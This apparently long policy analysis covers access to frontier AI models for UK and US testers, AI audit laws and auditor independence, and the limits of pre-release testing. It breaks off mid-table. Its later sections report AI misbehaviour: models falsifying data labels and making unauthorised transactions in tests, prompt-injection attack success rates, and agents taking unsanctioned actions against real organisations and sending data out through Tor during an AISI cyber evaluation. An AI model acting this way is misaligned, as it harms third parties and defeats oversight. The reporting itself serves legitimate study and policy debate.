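On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to secure American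 systems before sharing the models with allies. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports both that remark and de Zoete's statement that AISI had tested Astra before its release. Both can be true if American agencies finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it too. The request would then have imposed a delay rather than a ban. But a delay can be just as damaging to testing before release, because AISI has no time to report a weakness if a company launches its model as soon as the American review ends.

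Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Mint presents the decision as consistent with the White House request, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The company may have been following an official request or being cautious after the government restricted its models in June.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with American officials and developers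 at the United Nations and at a meeting hosted by the King in Scotland to retain access, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico report on 24 September and the Telegraph report on 11 October. This doesn't measure exactly how long AISI went without new models, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke.

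Narayan's speech also left some doubt about what access AISI had regained. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not name all the models AISI was testing, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was nevertheless very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

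He did not announce a legal right to that access. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans he set out that day contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses it wants ministers to correct.

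A statutory right of access would help if a company refused for its own reasons, but much less if the US government told it to refuse. The EU's right of access faces the same risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on seeing models first and also invest in areas such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. AISI could do much of that work without anyone's permission, but ministers would not learn from it what the next model can do.

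### The American export controls

The American government can stop a company from supplying a model to foreigners, but its testing centre cannot require access to one. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentioned reports that the administration was considering a system of pre-release approval. In June, President Trump instead signed an order for a voluntary process under which developers would share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said that this would not become a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

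In June the administration went further, placing an export control order on Anthropic that temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic did not block only its foreign customers.

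About two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI agreed. Its executives said the voluntary process in the president's order did not yet exist, so the company had no published procedure to follow or stated test to pass.

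The centre seems to have had little say in this. The Commerce Department, to which it belongs, formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer describes the real decision as the result of a struggle between people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The centre apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, when the political argument was already well under way.

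This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and Transformer says only that the tests "seem to have had little influence". The results may have shaped what officials believed about Mythos even if nobody cited them. But if the account is broadly right, the tests were not the reason for the decision. Unlike an EU order to reduce a systemic risk, the American order apparently did not have to be based on an evaluation, so Anthropic had no test result to dispute and no threshold to meet before it could offer the models again.

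The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* reports that the US government must now approve the partners who receive early access to advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but two people familiar with it told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access. Companies may find it difficult to refuse because the government has already used export controls against one of them.

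### The American centre's money, leadership and publications

The centre's budget for the work is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether to count the loan.

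Congress has considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its tasks into law. Some lawmakers wanted a much larger sum, but a House rule prevents such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. The company would gain from a well-staffed tester that understands its models, and it might also hope for a more predictable approval process.

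Besides its money problems, the centre has had repeated changes of leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job.

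The centre still has respected technical staff, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its work on AI safety. An acting director with another full-time job can keep that work going, but he is in a weaker position to insist on publishing a report the White House dislikes or to ask for a seat at a meeting about export controls.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre still published its findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and has continued to publish guidance, such as the October advice on incidents.

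The halt therefore seems to have mattered most for American models, which most American companies and agencies use. If the centre published only its findings on foreign models, a buyer comparing a Chinese model with an American one would read about the Chinese model's weaknesses and know much less about the American model. AISI has shown that a government can publish useful results about an American model without giving attackers instructions. There may be good security reasons to withhold details of a model's cyber abilities, but they would apply to Chinese models too.

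### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the purpose of the arrangement and the extent of the office's influence are not public.

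The case for having the centre report directly to the White House is that its test results could then have more influence on policy. The tests apparently counted for little in June because White House officials and a few senior ministers made the decisions, while the centre was part of a standards institute in the Commerce Department. If it reported directly to the White House, Fall's successor might be able to explain a test result to the president's advisers before they chose a policy. Some people told the Associated Press that closer contact could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

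AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and its interim director in late 2025 came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Transformer links AISI's influence across government partly to such connections. AISI has continued to publish findings about named models, which suggests that technical staff can work closely with a head of government and still publish.

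Critics fear that officials will change or suppress the centre's findings for political reasons or to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also worries that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An informal arrangement makes interference harder to prove because there may be no formal instruction for Congress to request.

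The critics have the stronger case at present. Before the new arrangement began, the same White House removed one director within days, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre also has no law of its own that sets out its duties. If it had a permanent director and a legal duty to publish its results, with exceptions for sensitive details, it could report to the White House with much less danger to its independence. Writing its existing tasks into law would help protect it from closure, but would not by itself stop officials from withholding a report.

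A practical test of the arrangement would be whether the centre can publish a finding that embarrasses a large American developer. More money and more meetings at the White House would suggest that the centre has influence, but not that it is independent.

### Is a test that a company can refuse an audit?

Some critics of voluntary testing argue that an examination that the examined party can refuse is not an audit. The argument depends on three premises:

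1. An audit tells outsiders whether a company meets a stated standard.
2. Outsiders can rely on the answer only if the company cannot prevent an unfavourable finding.
3. A company that can refuse the examination can prevent an unfavourable finding.

Suppose companies plan to release ten models in a year, and two of them have serious flaws that the companies already suspect. If the companies submit only the other eight, AISI may find no serious flaws. Its results would be accurate for those eight, but a minister who took them to describe the whole market would be badly misled.

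Companies often agree to audits that no law requires. A software firm may hire an auditor to check its security because its customers ask for a certificate. If the firm refuses, they can buy from someone else. The freedom to refuse can therefore make an audit worthless only if outsiders do not notice the refusal or the company loses nothing by it.

AISI's tests come much closer to that situation. AISI does not certify models, so customers cannot identify an untested model by its lack of a certificate. The public learned from a newspaper and a letter to MPs that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. Even then, customers could infer little about the model's safety from Anthropic's refusal to give AISI access, because Anthropic might have refused for political reasons.

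The power to demand every model would not be enough to turn AISI's tests into audits. The Commons committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds as a weakness, along with the lack of access. If Parliament fixed only the lack of access, AISI could test a model against the company's wishes but would still have no agreed standard for failing it.

Supporters of voluntary testing reply that cooperation gives testers earlier and fuller access than compulsion would. There is good evidence for this. The AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it deep access to their models for its work on safeguards, including non-public tools and details. It has also attacked the internal systems that leading companies use to monitor their own AI agents, to find out what those systems miss.

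The point about timing is particularly strong, because AISI tested Astra before its release under a voluntary agreement, whereas the EU's power over a model that has never been on the market is legally doubtful. The claim about depth is harder to assess. The Commission's powers of access could go further than anything AISI has described, but the Commission has not yet shown how well they work when a company resists.

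Cooperation also works best with companies that already take testing seriously. It does little to bring in a developer that sees no benefit in being tested, and AISI's experience in September shows that even a willing company may have to stop cooperating. Cooperation and compulsion can support each other if AISI continues to test by agreement and the law lets a separate regulator demand access only when a company refuses or gives inconsistent answers. The regulator would also need clear limits on its use of AISI's private reports, so that companies remain willing to cooperate.

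## Private auditors and their independence

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028. Private firms will carry out the audits, and each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. California has also passed laws on private AI auditors, and two members of Congress have drafted a scheme to license them. In September 2026 six technology companies promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators.

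The government institutes have too few testers to examine every released model, which is one reason to rely on private firms. A private firm can charge for audits and hire more people as demand grows. It can also pay them more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's salaries are lower than those in the private sector. They also cite projections that the world market for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI and the tools for making them, will reach up to $276 billion by 2030. That figure is the top of a range, so it is weak evidence of how many competent auditors there will be.

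Politicians who dislike regulation may also find private audits easier to accept. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. A law requiring companies to hire auditors does not need a large public body to run it, and companies can still write their own safety policies.

It is less clear what the government institutes should then do. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies ran their own evaluation systems or hired outsiders. An institute could test the same models alongside the auditors, set their methods, license them, or check a sample of their work. The draft federal law would have the American centre license auditors, but Illinois gives none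 of these jobs to a testing institute.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. No other state had required independent audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

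The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyber-attack or serious crime by a model, or a model that escapes control. The audit does not cover harms such as bad mortgage advice from a chatbot, even if many customers lose money.

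Section 10 also covers the reports that developers publish with new models, their summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether developers comply with it.

The framework must include thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the developer chooses them. If two developers release models that each complete 15 per cent of a set of simulated attacks, the auditor has to report a breach by the developer that set its threshold at 10 per cent, but not by the one that set it at 50 per cent. A developer can therefore make its audits easier to pass by setting higher thresholds.

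The Illinois legislation gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. It does not mention access to the model itself or require the auditor to run tests, and it lets developers make auditors read documents on the premises without copying them or taking notes. In practice, the auditor may spend most of its time checking whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether managers acted on the results. These checks provide useful information that AISI's tests do not. But an auditor that never tests the model may not notice that the company's own tests were weak.

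The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may first remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials receive the same redacted version, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. The attorney general could probably obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would need some other reason to suspect a breach before suing.

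The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent. Such a company may worry more about the published report than the fine, because customers and investors can read the report.

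Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of auditors. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit or be too close to the developers. The firm suggests that developers consider companies that already audit cybersecurity, which have until 2028 to learn about advanced models.

### California's optional audits

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a scheme for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. An auditor applies to the agency and describes its staff, methods and tests. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an auditor that misleads it, has a conflict of interest or does poor work.

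The California law, SB 813, covers any AI system or model, including those already in use. A hospital could hire a recognised auditor to examine a tool that summarises patients' notes. The Illinois law does not cover such a tool. SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit or to publish the result of one, but each recognised auditor must report yearly on its methods and funding.

A company might volunteer for an audit because it could help the company in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill gave companies a much stronger incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a court would have had to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop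 this presumption. Developers would have paid the certifiers, so a lenient certifier could have made money by selling protection from lawsuits.

The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An early draft on LegiPlex applied only to audits required by state law. If the final version has the same limit, the register will matter little at first for the most advanced models, because California does not require their developers to have an independent audit.

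Virginia has not gone as far. Its legislature has told state officials to study whether a scheme of verification organisations would work.

### The draft federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire an auditor licensed by the American centre. The centre could revoke a licence if the auditor lost its independence, broke the rules or used obsolete methods.

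These auditors would have a harder job than those in Illinois because they would check both whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A developer could fail the audit for promising too little. There is still no agreement on what level is acceptable, so two licensed auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

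Auditors would send their reports to the centre, and state attorneys general could request copies. An auditor could also refer a violation to federal or state prosecutors. Developers that broke the draft's transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, the fines would reach the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation in three days. Transformer points out that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

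The draft would protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. A small firm might otherwise refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt it. But the protection would leave a careless auditor with little to fear except losing its licence, so the scheme would depend heavily on how well the centre supervised auditors.

For three years, the draft would also block state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. It could displace the Illinois audits before they produced much evidence. Illinois has prepared for a less drastic change by letting developers comply instead with an equivalent or stricter federal law that the state has approved.

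Transformer reports that the draft's limits on state laws were too broad for most Democrats, leaving it almost no chance of passing in the present Congress, although the licensing section could return separately. Obernolte also drafted a later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation".

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

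On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company promised four layers of control. Its staff would monitor models during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside party would make its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls the outside party "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could therefore keep its promise by having an outside evaluator run tests, without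 an audit against a stated criterion.

The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check that the companies keep their promises. Reports to a board committee can still be useful, because they let an auditor bypass a manager who wants to ignore a problem, but customers and the government may not see them.

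Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators, letting them work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Unlike an outsider testing the public version, an embedded evaluator can examine a model that only employees use and ask the engineers about it. The companies can still limit or end that access.

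| | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | Draft federal Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit? | Large developers of advanced models | Companies that choose one | Large developers of advanced models | The six companies that signed |
| Against what criterion? | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | Standards for the risk or state law in question | The draft's rules, and an acceptable reduction of catastrophic risk | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
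| Who pays the auditor? | The developer may pay, but not by result | The company may pay market rates, but not by result | The developer hires the auditor | Not specified |
| Who sees the report? | The public and state officials, with parts removed | No rule on audit reports | The US centre, and state attorneys general on request | The company's board committee |
| Are deployed systems covered? | Released models and those in internal use, but not products that others build on them | Yes, both systems and models | Advanced models and decisions to deploy them | Models during training and deployment |

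### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent if the company it audits cannot stop it from reaching and reporting an unwelcome finding, or punish it for doing so. Independence depends on who owns the auditor, how it is paid, who works for it, who controls the audit's scope, and whether it is free to publish. An auditor may be more independent in some of these respects than in others.

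Ownership is the easiest aspect of independence to check. Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The rule may not cover a case in which one investor owns a large share of both. The European Commission has to consider such common ownership when it appoints its own experts.

Illinois and California both allow a developer to pay its auditor but forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. An auditor could still go easy on a developer whose business it needs next year, and neither law limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

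A strict limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client would be awkward at present. With a limit of 20 per cent, an auditor would need at least five clients. There are only a few very large developers, so a specialist firm might have to work for nearly all of them, and each would worry about its secrets reaching the others. The firm could take other work, such as testing banks' chatbots, but would then need a wider range of staff.

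Many people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a company that makes one or may want to later. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved but sets no waiting period for former employees. Disclosure is a sensible first step while experts are scarce, provided the developer does not remove it from the published copy.

An honest auditor can still produce a misleading report if the audit's scope is too narrow. If a company lets the auditor examine only its chatbot, the report will not cover the unreleased model that its engineers use every day. Illinois addresses part of this problem by fixing the scope in law, while the accord lets each company negotiate the scope with its auditor.

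If an auditor can't publish its own findings, outsiders may never learn of a bad result. In Illinois, the developer publishes the audit report and chooses what to remove. It must describe and justify the removals as far as security allows, but Section 10 gives the auditor no way to challenge them.

### An evaluator inside the company

Suppose an evaluation firm earns $5 million a year, $3 million of it from one developer. Neither company owns any of the other, and the fee does not depend on the results. Five of the firm's staff work in the developer's offices on its computers, and the contract lets the developer end their access at any time.

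In May the evaluators discover that engineers have been using a new model across the company for six weeks without the risk review that the developer's safety framework requires beforehand. A manager asks the evaluators to leave this out of their report because a newer model will replace this one in June. They refuse, and their passes don't work the next morning.

The firm knows a great deal about the breach, which it could hardly have learned by testing the public product. The firm also passes the ownership test. However, it depends on this client for 60 per cent of its income, the developer controls where it can look, and its notes are on computers it can no longer use. If the contract also forbids the firm to speak, the public and regulators may never hear about the missing review.

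An audit firm that depends heavily on one client might still qualify as an auditor under the Illinois Act. The Act allows the developer to pay the firm and to keep the audit work on the developer's premises. It does not define "financial interest", so a court would have to decide whether such dependence counts. If the firm left, the developer would still need an audit that year, but it could hire another firm, and Section 10 does not require it to tell the state why the first one left.

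These embedded evaluators are useful because engineers can act on their findings within days. But people outside the company should not treat the evaluators' silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. For outsiders to rely on them, evaluators should have fixed-term contracts that pay the full fee even if the developer ends their access. The developer should have to tell a regulator when it dismisses them, and they should be free to send the regulator an unredacted account of any serious breach. These terms would not require the developer to publish its secrets.

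Companies sometimes let outsiders report on embarrassing events, as OpenAI did with METR after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but companies can still refuse later investigations.

### The AI Office's scores for evaluators

The AI Office has proposed scoring the qualifications and independence of the external evaluators that providers use for their own assessments of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Separate rules cover the experts the Commission appoints.

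The Office presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published its report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be skilled at testing models. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The evaluators in the example above would probably do well on skill but badly on financial and operational independence.

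Experts from 19 organisations took part. They were generally positive about the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and how it would measure financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in its report, and said its views might change as the field develops.

Financial independence was likely to cause difficulty, since a small evaluator can rarely afford to turn away a large client. The participants also had an interest in the answer, because the Office chose them partly for their experience of evaluating advanced models, and some may later receive scores themselves. That experience makes their advice on what is practical valuable, but the Office should also hear from people who rely on evaluations without selling them, such as consumer groups and insurers.

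While evaluators are scarce, scoring their skill and independence has an advantage over a simple pass or fail, because the Office could accept a highly skilled evaluator with some ties to the provider and examine its work more closely. But if the scores were combined into a single total, skill could make up for dependence, and the Office might accept an expert who can find a flaw but is too dependent on the provider to report it. Separate scores, with a minimum for each, would avoid this.

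### Who checks the auditors?

If governments cannot hire enough testers, they could leave the audits to private firms and supervise the firms. The United States does roughly this with company accounts, which private firms audit. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Enron's auditor was large and well known, so an auditor's reputation is a poor substitute for inspection.

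Supervision would let a small institute influence many more audits than it could carry out. If eight developers each had an audit every year, the American centre might manage only one or two full audits itself, but it could probably read all eight reports, question the auditors and repeat a few of the most important tests. Private auditing firms could grow with demand, and the companies that create the risk would pay them.

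The main objection is that a supervisor without its own testers may be unable to tell good audits from bad ones. If an auditor stopped every simulated attack after too few tokens, someone who had run such tests would suspect the token limit, but an official who checked only the paperwork would see a clear result and complete logs. The draft federal Act would let the centre revoke a licence for obsolete methods, but the centre can recognise those only if its staff keep testing current models themselves.

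Supervision therefore saves less public money than it first appears. The institute needs fewer testers than it would to run a full programme of audits, but they must be at least as skilled as the auditors. They also need access to the models, and licensing an auditor does not automatically give them that access.

An institute is more likely to catch a flawed audit if it re-examines more of them. If one of eight audits is badly flawed, re-examining two at random gives a 25 per cent chance of choosing it, and re-examining four gives a 50 per cent chance. The institute can do better by choosing audits with warning signs, such as a sudden change of auditor or an unusually narrow scope. Illinois cannot easily do any of this, because its officials receive shortened reports and have no testing institute to consult.

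Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the United Kingdom's AISI help set the requirements for firms that test AI for sensitive uses, especially in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms that met them, and public bodies could choose suppliers from the resulting list. AISI would also keep developing its Inspect software, so that new firms would not have to build their own.

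The proposal has several strengths. Public contracts would give new firms some income that does not come from AI developers, which would help with the hardest part of independence. A separate body would judge the firms, so AISI would not have to defend its own approvals. The government has already planned an £11 million fund for new assurance technology.

Certification would show that a firm is competent to test AI, but a buyer could easily mistake it for approval of the system the firm tested. Certification would not give the firm a right to examine an American developer's unreleased model. Ministers would also have to widen AISI's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff. If the new work took the best testers away from testing, AISI would gradually lose the knowledge it needs to set the requirements.

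## Why a test before release may not describe the system in use

A regulator would like to be able to say that a model passed its tests before release, so the system that people now use is acceptable. That conclusion follows only if all of these statements are true:

1. The company released the same version of the model that the testers examined.
2. The released system has the same safeguards.
3. It has the same tools and instructions.
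4. Its users give it tasks like those in the test.
5. The testers ran enough trials to find rare failures.
6. The model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test.

The regulator also needs an agreed standard for passing, which does not yet exist for most of the dangers that the institutes test.

### Versions, safeguards and instructions

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to break into. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI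 had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter safeguards. The result is good evidence of what the model can do without safeguards, but it does not show how often the product would help a customer attack a network.

A reassuring result can be just as hard to apply to the product, because developers may keep training a model after they give testers an early version, and they update models already released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones the company launched.

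Safeguards can also differ between users of the same product. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from people the company has flagged as high risk, and it applies stricter rules on some subjects to users it believes are under 18. A tester with an ordinary adult account would not encounter these added restrictions.

Instructions can affect a system's behaviour as much as the choice of model does. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software on tasks designed to induce mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38 per cent of the time without a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval, and 7.4 per cent of the time with the policy. A business that builds a product on such a model without the policy could end up with a system about five times as likely to spend money without permission as the one OpenAI offers its own users.

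### Users and tasks

Zero Energy differed from a real company's network in several ways that made the attack easier. It had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A fault in the router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

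Other differences may have made the test too hard. According to AISI, the models might do even better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person to guide them. The test also did not cover how a model could help a human attacker, which is how many criminals would use it. A regulator cannot adjust the score up or down for all these differences, because nobody has measured the size of each effect.

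### How many failures can a clean test miss?

Suppose testers run a system 1,000 times, with each run independent, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.3 per cent. The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

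A quick way to find the limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs. (The Wilson method, which also allows for error in the other direction, gives a slightly higher limit of 0.38 per cent for 1,000 runs.)

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
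| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Testers can afford the number of runs in the last row only for short tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000 and three million would cost about $504 million. An agent that works for hours also has many more opportunities to go wrong.

A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception by AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no false labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test would have shown correctly that Astra falsified them much less often, but it would probably also have suggested that Astra never did.

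Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels. The failure rate in the first experiment therefore applies only to prompts without that explanation, which a business using the model might not know to include.

### Why uses are not random draws from a test

The calculation assumes that every use resembles a question picked at random from the test. Real customers do not choose their questions that way.

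A hypothetical bank chatbot gives a wrong answer to 0.01 per cent of ordinary questions and 5 per cent of questions about a dead relative's account. The bank tests it on 1,000 questions, ten of them about bereavement. The chatbot has a better than even chance of making no errors, and if it makes none, the bank concludes that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. This is correct for that mixture of questions. But if a tenth of the questions after release are about bereavement, the chatbot will fail about 5,100 times in a million uses, compared with the maximum of 3,000 that the bank expected.

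Attackers make the problem worse because they look for prompts that make the system fail. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 prompts on Astra that had instructions hidden in material such as web pages. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on other customers.

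Failures can also happen all at once, since changing one line of a chatbot's instructions may cause the same mistake in thousands of conversations that afternoon. A regulator who knows only that the system averages 300 failures a day therefore knows little about how many happen on the worst day.

Some tests exaggerate the failure rate. OpenAI chooses difficult conversations for several of its safety tests and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A regulator that multiplied those rates by the number of daily users would greatly overestimate the harm.

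Developers can reduce the mismatch by basing the test on real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, cut each conversation off partway and had Astra produce the next turn. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063 per cent) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. OpenAI considers the test more useful for judging risks inside the company than outside it, because outsiders use the model differently.

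### The July 2026 incident at the UK institute

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the related evaluations within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while trying to solve a cyber challenge.

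AISI compared two simulated networks by testing seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking attempts. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
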